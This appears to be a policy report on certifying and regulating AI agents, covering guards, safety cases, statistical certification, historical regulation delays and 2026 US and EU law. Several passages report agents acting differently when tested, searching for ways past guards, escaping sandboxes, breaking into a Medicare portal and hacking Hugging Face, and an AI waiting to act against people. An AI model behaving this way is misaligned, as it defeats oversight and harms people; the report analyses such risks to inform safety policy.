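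An agent could behave better in tests than in real use without planning to deceive anyone. Developers train models in many artificial situations and reward good behaviour there, so a model could learn to behave well specifically in situations of that kind. As with deliberate deception, the 3/*N* rule would then give an upper limit only on how often the agent fails in tests, and its failure rate in real use could be far higher. Testing more copies of the agent would make the estimate for tests more precise but would not show how often it fails in real use.

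Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by replaying tasks from real use. They can also monitor the agent after release, when its situation is real, but by then it can do real harm. Neither method measures how often the agent recognizes a test, so testers cannot correct their results for it.

### Guards around an untrusted agent

When engineers cannot trust a component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a simple and thoroughly tested component that checks the untrusted one's actions while it runs and blocks the unsafe ones. This makes sense when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In their example, a nuclear reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and a range within which the reactor is safe, rather than a detailed model of the core.

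A guard for the office agent might allow payments only to known suppliers, up to $5,000 each and $20,000 a day. If the guard works and the agent has no other way to pay, the company cannot lose more than $20,000 a day through payments, whether the agent is unreliable, misaligned or under a criminal's control. The guard reduces the losses from the agent's failures without improving the agent, and Gabriel's method of releasing first and repairing later requires those losses to be small.

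Guards can also make testing manageable. If an agent attempts a dangerous payment in one task out of 10,000, and the guard misses one in 10,000 of those attempts, a dangerous payment gets through once in 100 million tasks, provided the two failures are unrelated. Testers could confirm each rate with about 30,000 trials, whereas testing the whole system directly would take about 300 million. British guidelines for nuclear power from the early 1990s used similar reasoning. They did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also needed separate protection.

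The multiplication is valid only if the failures are unrelated. An agent that searches for a way past the guard will tend to find the payments the guard misses, and in the worst case the guard adds no protection. Even without such a search, separate programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than by chance.

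There is reason to be careful about using one AI model to guard another, because both may make the same mistakes. Tan reports a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A guard written in a few lines of ordinary code is less likely to share the agent's mistakes.

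A simple guard like this can enforce only the rules that someone has managed to write down. Tan distinguishes between a checker that applies its rule correctly and a rule that captures what people need. The payment guard can compare an invoice with a list of suppliers, but it cannot check whether the supplier did the work. A rule that blocks misleading emails or bad medical advice while allowing good emails and advice would be much harder to write. An agent could also do harm through a series of actions that each follow the rules.

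Blocking an action is not always safe. An office agent can usually stop and wait for a person, which gives it an advantage over an autopilot, but an agent that controls a patient's drugs may do as much harm by stopping as by continuing.

### Approval for a narrow use

The eight steps become much easier if a regulator approves one use of an AI system rather than the system in general. In the best example, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center work on software that tells pilots how to avoid a collision.

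The correct advice is already known. Engineers have calculated it for a very large number of combinations of position, direction and speed, and stored it in a table. But the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Christensen and colleagues used simplified, open-source versions of the system and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a small neural network to reproduce the table.
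2. They compared the network's advice with the table at every entry. The best designs got at least 97 percent of the entries right.
3. They stored the correct advice for the remaining entries in a much smaller table.
4. When the system runs, it looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

The network and its table of corrections together give the right advice at every entry in the original table, even though nobody can explain how the network works. A worse network would need more corrections but would be just as safe. The guarantee assumes that the original table is right, and it does not cover situations between its entries. The real systems also have tables up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

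This method needs a complete list of situations and the correct response to each. Nobody has such a list for an office agent, or for almost anything else people want agents to do. But there are intermediate cases, such as Tan's analysis of part of an aircraft wing. Tan divided the analysis into 17 tasks and decided in advance what AI could do in each. An AI model wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and this program had to pass 23 automatic checks before anyone could use it. Established software calculated the stresses. The results looked favourable, but the evidence that they were precise enough was incomplete, so the procedure referred the question to an engineer instead of recording a pass.

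Approving an agent for a narrow use does little good if the agent can act outside it. A hospital might approve a general-purpose agent only to book appointments, but telling it to do nothing else wouldn't guarantee that it complied. The hospital would also have to withhold permissions for other work, such as changing prescriptions. Each new use would then need its own hazard analysis and evidence, which would be expensive. Buyers like general-purpose agents largely because they can assign new tasks without asking anyone, and they would lose that freedom where each use required approval.

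### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides a broad claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. A safety case suits new technology better than a fixed list of tests because the developer can use whatever evidence it has, as long as it explains why that evidence is enough.

For the office agent, a developer might claim that the company cannot lose more than $20,000 a day in payments. That would follow from three smaller claims: the agent has no bank passwords of its own, every payment goes through the guard, and the guard enforces the limit. Engineers can check all three without understanding the model. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from nuclear power. A civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right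 material. This argument is much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely.

It is harder to argue that the agent will not *try* to do harm, because most of the evidence comes from its behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to ask how much a piece of evidence adds to their belief in a claim, and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. Suppose an assessor thinks an agent is 90 percent likely to be safe, and a safe agent passes a certain test 99 percent of the time. The less likely an unsafe agent is to pass, the more a pass should reassure the assessor.

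| Chance that an unsafe agent passes | Assessor's belief that the agent is safe after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 99.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 94.7 percent |
| 95 percent | 90.4 percent |

If unsafe agents usually recognise the test and behave well, a pass tells the assessor almost nothing.

People who write safety cases usually want approval, so they may notice the evidence that helps them and overlook the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and this bias the main dangers of the method. They want writers to record every doubt about the argument, then either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also suggest that someone write a case for the opposite conclusion.

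Lee and colleagues explain why a safety case for AI is harder to keep up to date than one for a railway or a power station. Once engineers have checked a traditional system against fixed requirements, its safety case changes little until the next redesign. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. Some argue that a model is safe because it cannot do a certain kind of harm, such as a serious cyberattack, but this can be true of one model and no longer true of its successor. Others argue that a model is no worse than the system it replaces, but Lee and colleagues note that often nobody certified the older system either.

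A safety case therefore organises evidence but cannot make up for missing evidence. Today it could justify a limit on the office agent's payments, but not yet giving the agent unlimited access to the company's money on the grounds that it can be trusted.

### Levy and Perl's statistical certificate

Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 that regulators certify neural networks statistically, without looking inside them. A public authority would first decide how often a system may fail and over what range of inputs. The developer would then have to show that the system stays within that limit. They point out that none of the major laws and frameworks on AI gives a figure for acceptable risk, and that choosing one is a decision for society, not for engineers. Even if their test has problems, a public limit on failures would make it much clearer what a developer had promised.

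Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its neural network detects a pedestrian in a camera image. The test starts with an image that the network classifies correctly. A program makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratch on the lens, and records how close the network comes to a wrong answer on each. If these scores follow a bell curve, the program can use the curve to estimate the chance of a wrong answer, even if none has occurred. It repeats this for many images, averages the results and calculates how far off the average could be.

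Estimating from a curve takes far fewer tests than waiting for failures. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 percent of the true figures and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. But those failures were much more common than the one in a billion per hour that Levy and Perl propose for the braking system. Very rare failures lie far out in the tail of the curve, where there are few or no results to check it against. Butler and Finelli warned against the same kind of extrapolation from measurable failure rates to unmeasurable ones.

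The averaging runs into a problem of its own. Levy and Perl use a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit the error in the average. To keep the error below *d* with 99 percent confidence, the formula requires about

4.6 / (2*d*²)

images. If *d* is one in a billion, that is about 2.3 billion billion images. A computer that tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. For a limit of one in 1,000, it would need only 2.3 million images, so the method looks much more practical for modest claims.

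The certificate also does not cover inputs outside the agreed range, deliberate attacks or changes in the conditions of use. The developer must repeat the test after each significant update. Because the test starts from images that the network gets right, someone must measure its ordinary mistakes separately. Random sampling can miss a small group of inputs on which the network fails badly. Levy and Perl acknowledge most of these limits. They have not certified a real system, and they describe the braking example as a proof of concept.

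Certification methods fit language models less well than cameras. When researchers introduced random typing errors into text, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close to the true figures, and replacing words with synonyms usually produced a bell curve. But these tests concern a single classification. An agent takes a long series of actions, each of which changes what it encounters next, and there may be many acceptable ways to do a task. The exclusion of attacks also matters more for agents, because anyone who can email an agent can try to manipulate it.

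### The aviation standard for machine learning

Aviation has not finished its rules for neural networks. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, are writing a joint standard for machine-learning components, called ED-324 or ARP6983. Tan describes it as still a draft in October 2026, and Zietsman gives December 2026 as the target completion date.

The aviation industry needs a new standard because nobody can trace the individual numbers in a neural network to requirements, as developers must do for code under DO-178. Zietsman quotes a report on neural networks in aviation that concluded "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Under the new approach, developers would trace a model to the data that produced it and define all the conditions in which it will operate. They would then show that its performance stays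 within statistical limits in those conditions.

Most progress so far has been with less critical functions. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted some machine-learning systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, into the existing certification process up to level C, where a failure would significantly reduce safety but not normally kill anyone. They consider the standard methods insufficient for more critical functions. They also cite guidance from the European regulator that no finite set of tests can show a network is correct across a very large range of inputs.

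The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about other industries. It finds that governments have made progress with guidance on AI, but guidance alone cannot meet the strict demands of safety-critical systems. The report says manufacturers should show that such systems are safe enough before broad use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. It says existing rules may be adequate for some kinds of machine learning but perhaps not for generative AI, which most of today's agents run on.

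ED-324 could eventually help a manufacturer certify a network that recognises runways, because engineers can specify what a runway looks like and when the network will have to find one. A company seeking approval for a general-purpose agent would still have to define the conditions in which the agent will work, but customers choose those conditions after they buy the agent.

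## Would comparable checks for AI agents arrive in time?

Medicine, aviation and finance already have some checks, although none were written with AI agents in mind. General-purpose agents face few binding checks, and US law doesn't require anyone to approve them. Governments have sometimes imposed strict rules within a year of a disaster, so the law could still catch up quickly. But standards that engineers could apply have often taken much longer, and the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months.

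### How long earlier responses took

The table counts from the failure that people most often connect with each rule.

| Field | Failure | Binding rule | Working standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | September 1908: first passenger dies in a powered aircraft | May 1926: Air Commerce Act (almost 18 years) | 1927: first type certificate (18½ years) |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018: Lion Air crash | March 2019: grounding (4½ months) | November 2020: FAA approves the revised software (2 years) |
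| Drug safety | October 1937: deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide | June 1938: Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (8 months) | 1938: FDA starts reviewing new drugs |
| Drug trials | November 1961: maker withdraws thalidomide in West Germany | October 1962: Kefauver-Harris Amendments (11 months) | 1970: FDA defines an adequate trial (8½ years) |
| US submarines | April 1963: loss of the Thresher | June 1963: SUBSAFE programme (under 2 months) | December 1963: certification criteria (8 months) |
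| Medical-device software | June 1985: first Therac-25 overdose | November 1990: Safe Medical Devices Act (5½ years) | 1997: design controls (12 years) |

A binding rule came within a year in four of the six cases. But a rule followed in all six, so they probably make governments look quicker than they usually are. The delay also depends on which event one counts from. The Thresher was the sixteenth submarine the US Navy had lost outside combat since 1915, and the first known victim of thalidomide was born in December 1956, almost five years before doctors identified the cause. The Therac-25 accidents may have had little to do with the rules that came after them.

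### The Thresher and SUBSAFE

The Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank with 129 people aboard on April 10, 1963, during a test dive about 220 miles east of Cape Cod. The crew told an escort ship that they had "minor difficulties" and were trying to make the submarine rise by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. A few minutes later the hull collapsed.

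The Navy's investigators thought the accident had probably gone like this:

1. A joint in a seawater pipe gave way in the engine room.
2. Spray from the leak short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down.
3. Without the reactor, the submarine could not drive itself to the surface.
4. The crew tried to blow the tanks, but moisture in the compressed air froze and blocked the pipes.

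Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in 2003 that the Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new method, doing only as much testing as they could without delaying the vessel. About 14 percent of those joints were substandard. At that rate the whole submarine would have had more than 400 substandard joints, but the shipyard kept to its schedule.

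Bruce Rule, who had analysed underwater sound recordings for the Navy, later disputed this account. He argued that an electrical fault stopped the reactor first and that there was no major flooding until the hull collapsed. The Navy improved the pipes, the ballast system and the procedure for restarting a reactor without waiting to be certain of the cause, so its remedy did not depend on one theory of the accident.

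The Navy set up SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let a submarine recover if water gets in. For each part, the builder must keep records of what it is made of, how workers installed it and what tests it passed. If the records are missing, the Navy treats the part as uncertified, even if it looks sound. The managers responsible for cost and schedule can waive a requirement only if separate technical and safety offices agree.

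The Navy's submarine losses outside combat killed 454 people between 1915 and 1963. Since then, the Navy has lost only the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, for reasons that are still unclear. The Navy had postponed the work the Scorpion needed for certification.

The record is good, but a little less overwhelming than it sounds. Many of the submarines lost early on were primitive. From 1945 to 1963 the Navy lost three submarines outside combat. One burned and another sank after a collision, and neither fires nor collisions are SUBSAFE's main concern. Without the programme, if flooding alone had sunk one submarine every 18 years, the Navy could have expected three such losses in the 54 years to 2017, with a 5 percent chance of none. More direct evidence came in 2005, when the San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the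 crew brought the submarine home. SUBSAFE's narrow scope also leaves other risks uncovered. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the Miami, and the Navy scrapped it.

A comparable programme for AI agents might certify only what lets people stop an agent and recover from its mistakes, such as its permissions, the backups it cannot reach and the means of shutting it down.

### Two drug disasters

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour but not the safety, and no law required safety tests. Over 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors to find the remaining bottles, but it could legally seize them only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained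 alcohol.

Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and it passed one in June 1938. The law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

In September 1960, the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and was particularly worried about nerve damage. Each time Merrell sent more evidence, she found that inadequate too, which restarted the 60-day review period. She was still holding up the application when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, because doctors had linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Even without approval, the United States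 had 17 known cases, partly because Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for trials.

Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market without foreseeing the birth defects, because Merrell had failed to show that the drug was safe. This is probably the best historical argument for requiring approval of AI agents before anyone knows how they will fail.

Thalidomide led Congress to strengthen the law again. From October 1962, companies also had to show in "adequate and well-controlled" trials that a drug worked, and they could no longer sell it just because the FDA had not objected. The FDA took until 1970 to specify in its regulations what such a trial had to include.

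### What made some responses fast

The quick responses followed failures that people could see, trace to a product and survive. Somebody also had the power to act. The Navy owned its submarines and could order them to stay in shallow water. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX in a day once it decided to. Congress had no such ready-made power over drugs, but in both 1937 and 1961 it was already discussing a bill, and the disaster persuaded enough members to vote for it.

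Financial markets fit the same pattern. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Automated trading seems to have made the fall worse. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission, which already regulated the exchanges, approved new circuit breakers to halt trading in any share whose price moved too far too fast. It also required brokers to limit their automated orders. Even so, in August 2012 faulty software lost the broker Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes, though the company bore the loss and the market kept operating.

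When the response was slow, at least one of these conditions was usually missing. Thalidomide harmed fetuses months before birth, and the patients were spread across many doctors, so tracing the harm to the drug took years. Staff at the Yakima hospital saw a burn but could not attribute it to the Therac-25. In 1908, no agency had authority over aircraft.

AI agents do not fit neatly on either side. Developers usually have logs that make a failure easier to attribute than a birth defect, provided they check the logs and share what they find. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A failure that removed people's ability to correct agents would not count as survivable here. Whether an authority is in place depends on where the agent works.

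### What binds AI agents in December 2026

Industry regulators already cover some agents. A medical device that contains an agent must still meet the FDA's rules, and an autopilot that contains one must still meet the FAA's. But these regulators judge products by their intended use and have no general authority over an agent that reads email, writes code and pays bills.

The European Union has the broadest law, and adopted it without waiting for a catastrophe. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most powerful models to also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. The Act's stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start that month too. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to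 delay them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. One reason was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would need to comply.

California and New York have passed laws that require disclosure from developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, but not a regulator's approval before release. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish such frameworks.

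Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
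| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would cover a model before its developer uses it internally, at least as Hashim and colleagues describe them. That matters because the Medicare breach came from an agent that OpenAI had not released. The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would begin only 18 months after the law passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

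Congress can draft bills quickly, but passing them may take longer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. But according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A law would also need people to carry it out, and CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would have to keep up with every major release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that one proposed approval requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It also points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might be able to do the assessments itself, faster and more independently than a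 new industry of private assessors. The FDA's experience offers some support for this, since the agency had only seven full-time doctors reviewing drugs when Kelsey held up thalidomide.

### What companies have promised to do themselves

Voluntary checks have arrived faster than laws. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they agreed in December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies can withdraw without breaking any law, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

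OpenAI has gone further and twice stopped some of its own training. It announced the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which developers run tests (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company also paused because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy.

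The pause led to stronger security. But in September agents got out again, and OpenAI stopped training a second time because the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). The second pause lasted until October 1.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current safeguards, which include the ban on live internet access during training and a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That may be too slow for some failures, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

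OpenAI also wants any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning to have structured safety documents before it continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Asking for such documents during development, and not only before release, is unusual for a company, and it covers the stage when most of OpenAI's published incidents happened.

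These measures show that a company may accept some delay when no law requires it. But both pauses were short, OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume, and its rivals did not have to stop. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They asked for mandatory audits that the companies do not control.

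### How much AI could change during a delay

The most widely used measure of how fast AI agents are improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier models' time horizons at four months, compared with METR's older estimate of seven.

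If the doubling time stays the same, the time horizon grows during a delay by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 doublings, or about 23 times | 15 doublings, or about 33,000 times |
| 7 months | 2.6 doublings, or about 6 times | 8.6 doublings, or about 380 times |

The SAFE AI Act has an 18-month wait, and about five years passed between the first Therac-25 overdose and the Safe Medical Devices Act. Suppose a model can do a task today that takes a person one working day. After 18 months, it would be able to do a task that takes a person a month at the faster rate, or six working days at the slower rate. After five years, the task would be one that takes a person 131 years at the faster rate, or about a year and a half at the slower rate.

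The 131-year figure mainly shows how much a small change in the doubling time matters over five years. It shouldn't be taken literally, because there are hardly any tasks of that length to test. The 18-month figures are easier to believe, and they suggest that regulators who start writing a standard now would be writing it for agents quite unlike the ones in use when it takes effect.

METR's other recent finding supports the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace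 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. At double the pace, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to, or as much as 20 to 52 months did over the full range of estimates. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

### Why the extrapolation may fail

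Measurement error is a small part of the problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but with a doubling every four months, that would shift any forecast by only about five months.

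A bigger doubt is whether the fast trend can last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at ten times a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and they could not keep doing so once that share was large.

The tasks may also be unrepresentative, because work with a clear right answer is the easiest to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included work that requires more judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI, when they updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research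 organisation, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend most directly, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Extrapolating METR's measurements to September 2026 gives the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure inside Google, which would make the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implies.

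Naam acknowledges that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be ahead, and that some of the tasks staff gave their models may have been impossible. His comparison is still a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of what agents will do in an ordinary office, but it is less reassuring about safety. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal did not need to be reliable at office work, and models have improved fastest at tasks with a clear result, such as hacking.

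### Does safety already slow adoption?

If agents spread slowly into dangerous work, regulators have more time than they would appear to from how fast the models are improving. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and from adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Adoption of earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades.

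They think it is slowest where mistakes are costly. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation where people might use it. A tool from the health-software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can go wrong. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew.

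Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulation enforces much of this caution, and that regulators can extend it when new dangers appear, citing the Flash Crash as an example. On this view, the checks do not have to develop as fast as the models, because a more capable model in a laboratory cannot harm patients until a hospital adopts it.

Adoption since 2025 partly supports them. The agents in Anthropic's sample were concentrated in software engineering, insurers have been withdrawing coverage, and a security executive expected large companies to adopt OpenClaw much more slowly than hobbyists. We would expect this if serious failures deterred people.

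But people have started to use AI much more intensively. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of American work hours in August 2024. Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with it. They are a self-selected group in a single field, so their usage does not refute the general claim about adoption, but it shows that habits can change within two years when a tool is useful enough.

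Dangerous uses can also spread without any institution deciding to adopt them. When OpenAI launched a health service in January 2026, it said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. They did not need a hospital to buy ChatGPT, and no regulator had cleared it as a medical device. These were mostly conversations, but an agent that reads a patient's records and books treatment could enter medicine the same way.

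The events of 2026 are hardest to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and hacked Hugging Face during the company's internal work. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect anyone from an agent that gets out of the lab on its own. The harm was limited in both cases, so their view may still hold for most of the damage that AI does, but it offers little reassurance about the worst kinds.

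### Will people heed a warning shot?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable failure that alerts people to a larger danger. The Thresher and Elixir Sulfanilamide disasters were warning shots, and anyone who expects AI regulation to follow a disaster is counting on a warning shot from AI too.

Carlsmith expects some warning shots but doubts they will be enough. People may miss them, dismiss them as ordinary bugs, or disagree about what they mean. They may also correct the behaviour they saw but not its cause, so the problem returns in a more capable system that hides it better. And an agent that understood its situation might wait to act against people until it was likely to succeed, in which case the worst agents would give no warning.

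All three of the ordinary problems appeared in 2026. OpenAI missed the Medicare breach for weeks, and its first repairs after the Hugging Face attack did not hold. There was also disagreement about whether Anthropic's models had reached the early-warning threshold that its safety policy had set in advance for AI that speeds up AI research. The company's August risk report did not conclude that they had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

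On the other hand, a demonstration of what a model could do was enough to start the political response before any disaster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change in Washington afterwards, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. The summer's incidents added to the pressure, and by December Congress had three detailed proposals.

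It is too early to say that Congress has failed to respond. Less than six months have passed since the Medicare breach, and Congress took eight months after the first reported deaths to pass the 1938 drug law, even though the bill was already five years old. But the 1937 disaster killed more than 100 people, and lawmakers could picture the next one. The agent incidents so far have given warning without killing anyone, but that also makes them easy to forget.

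### The case against acting early

Regulators can also act too early. In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge described the dilemma that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

Rules written early can fit later technology poorly, as the EU found. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the launch of ChatGPT, and the draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. According to CSIS, legislators then had to scramble to deal with generative models because these have no single intended use. Aviation had a milder version of the problem when companies struggled to get credit for mathematical proofs under a standard that called for tests. If a government had written detailed rules for AI agents in 2023, it would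 probably have focused on what chatbots say and barely covered permissions, backups or agents that recognise when they are being tested.

An early law can also block a better one. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock considered its safety provisions the best yet proposed at the federal level, but thought the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the suspension. In October, Hashim (2026) made a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* about a draft Anthropic had circulated. He feared that passing a weak bill while Congress was willing to act would use up the chance to pass a stronger one.

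These are good reasons to keep technical methods out of a statute, but weaker reasons to have no statute at all. The 1938 drug law made companies responsible for producing safety evidence and gave the FDA time to object, without telling companies how to test a drug. It worked against thalidomide, a danger nobody in 1938 could have described. Congress could do the same for AI agents in high-stakes uses and leave the methods to a regulator, who can revise them more easily.

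The comparison is limited because toxicologists in 1938 already knew how to test whether a drug killed animals, whereas nobody has an equally convincing test for a general-purpose agent. A regulator with Kelsey's powers might have to choose between refusing nearly every such agent and approving some on evidence it does not trust. Companies would fight a refusal hard, particularly if their foreign rivals faced no such rule.

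The power to halt a model is easier to create, since a regulator can use it before anyone has agreed on how to certify agents. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX 20 months before it approved the repaired version. The SAFE AI Act would create such a power through emergency orders. An order helps only if somebody has noticed the danger and the developer can still stop every copy of the model. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights that others have downloaded.
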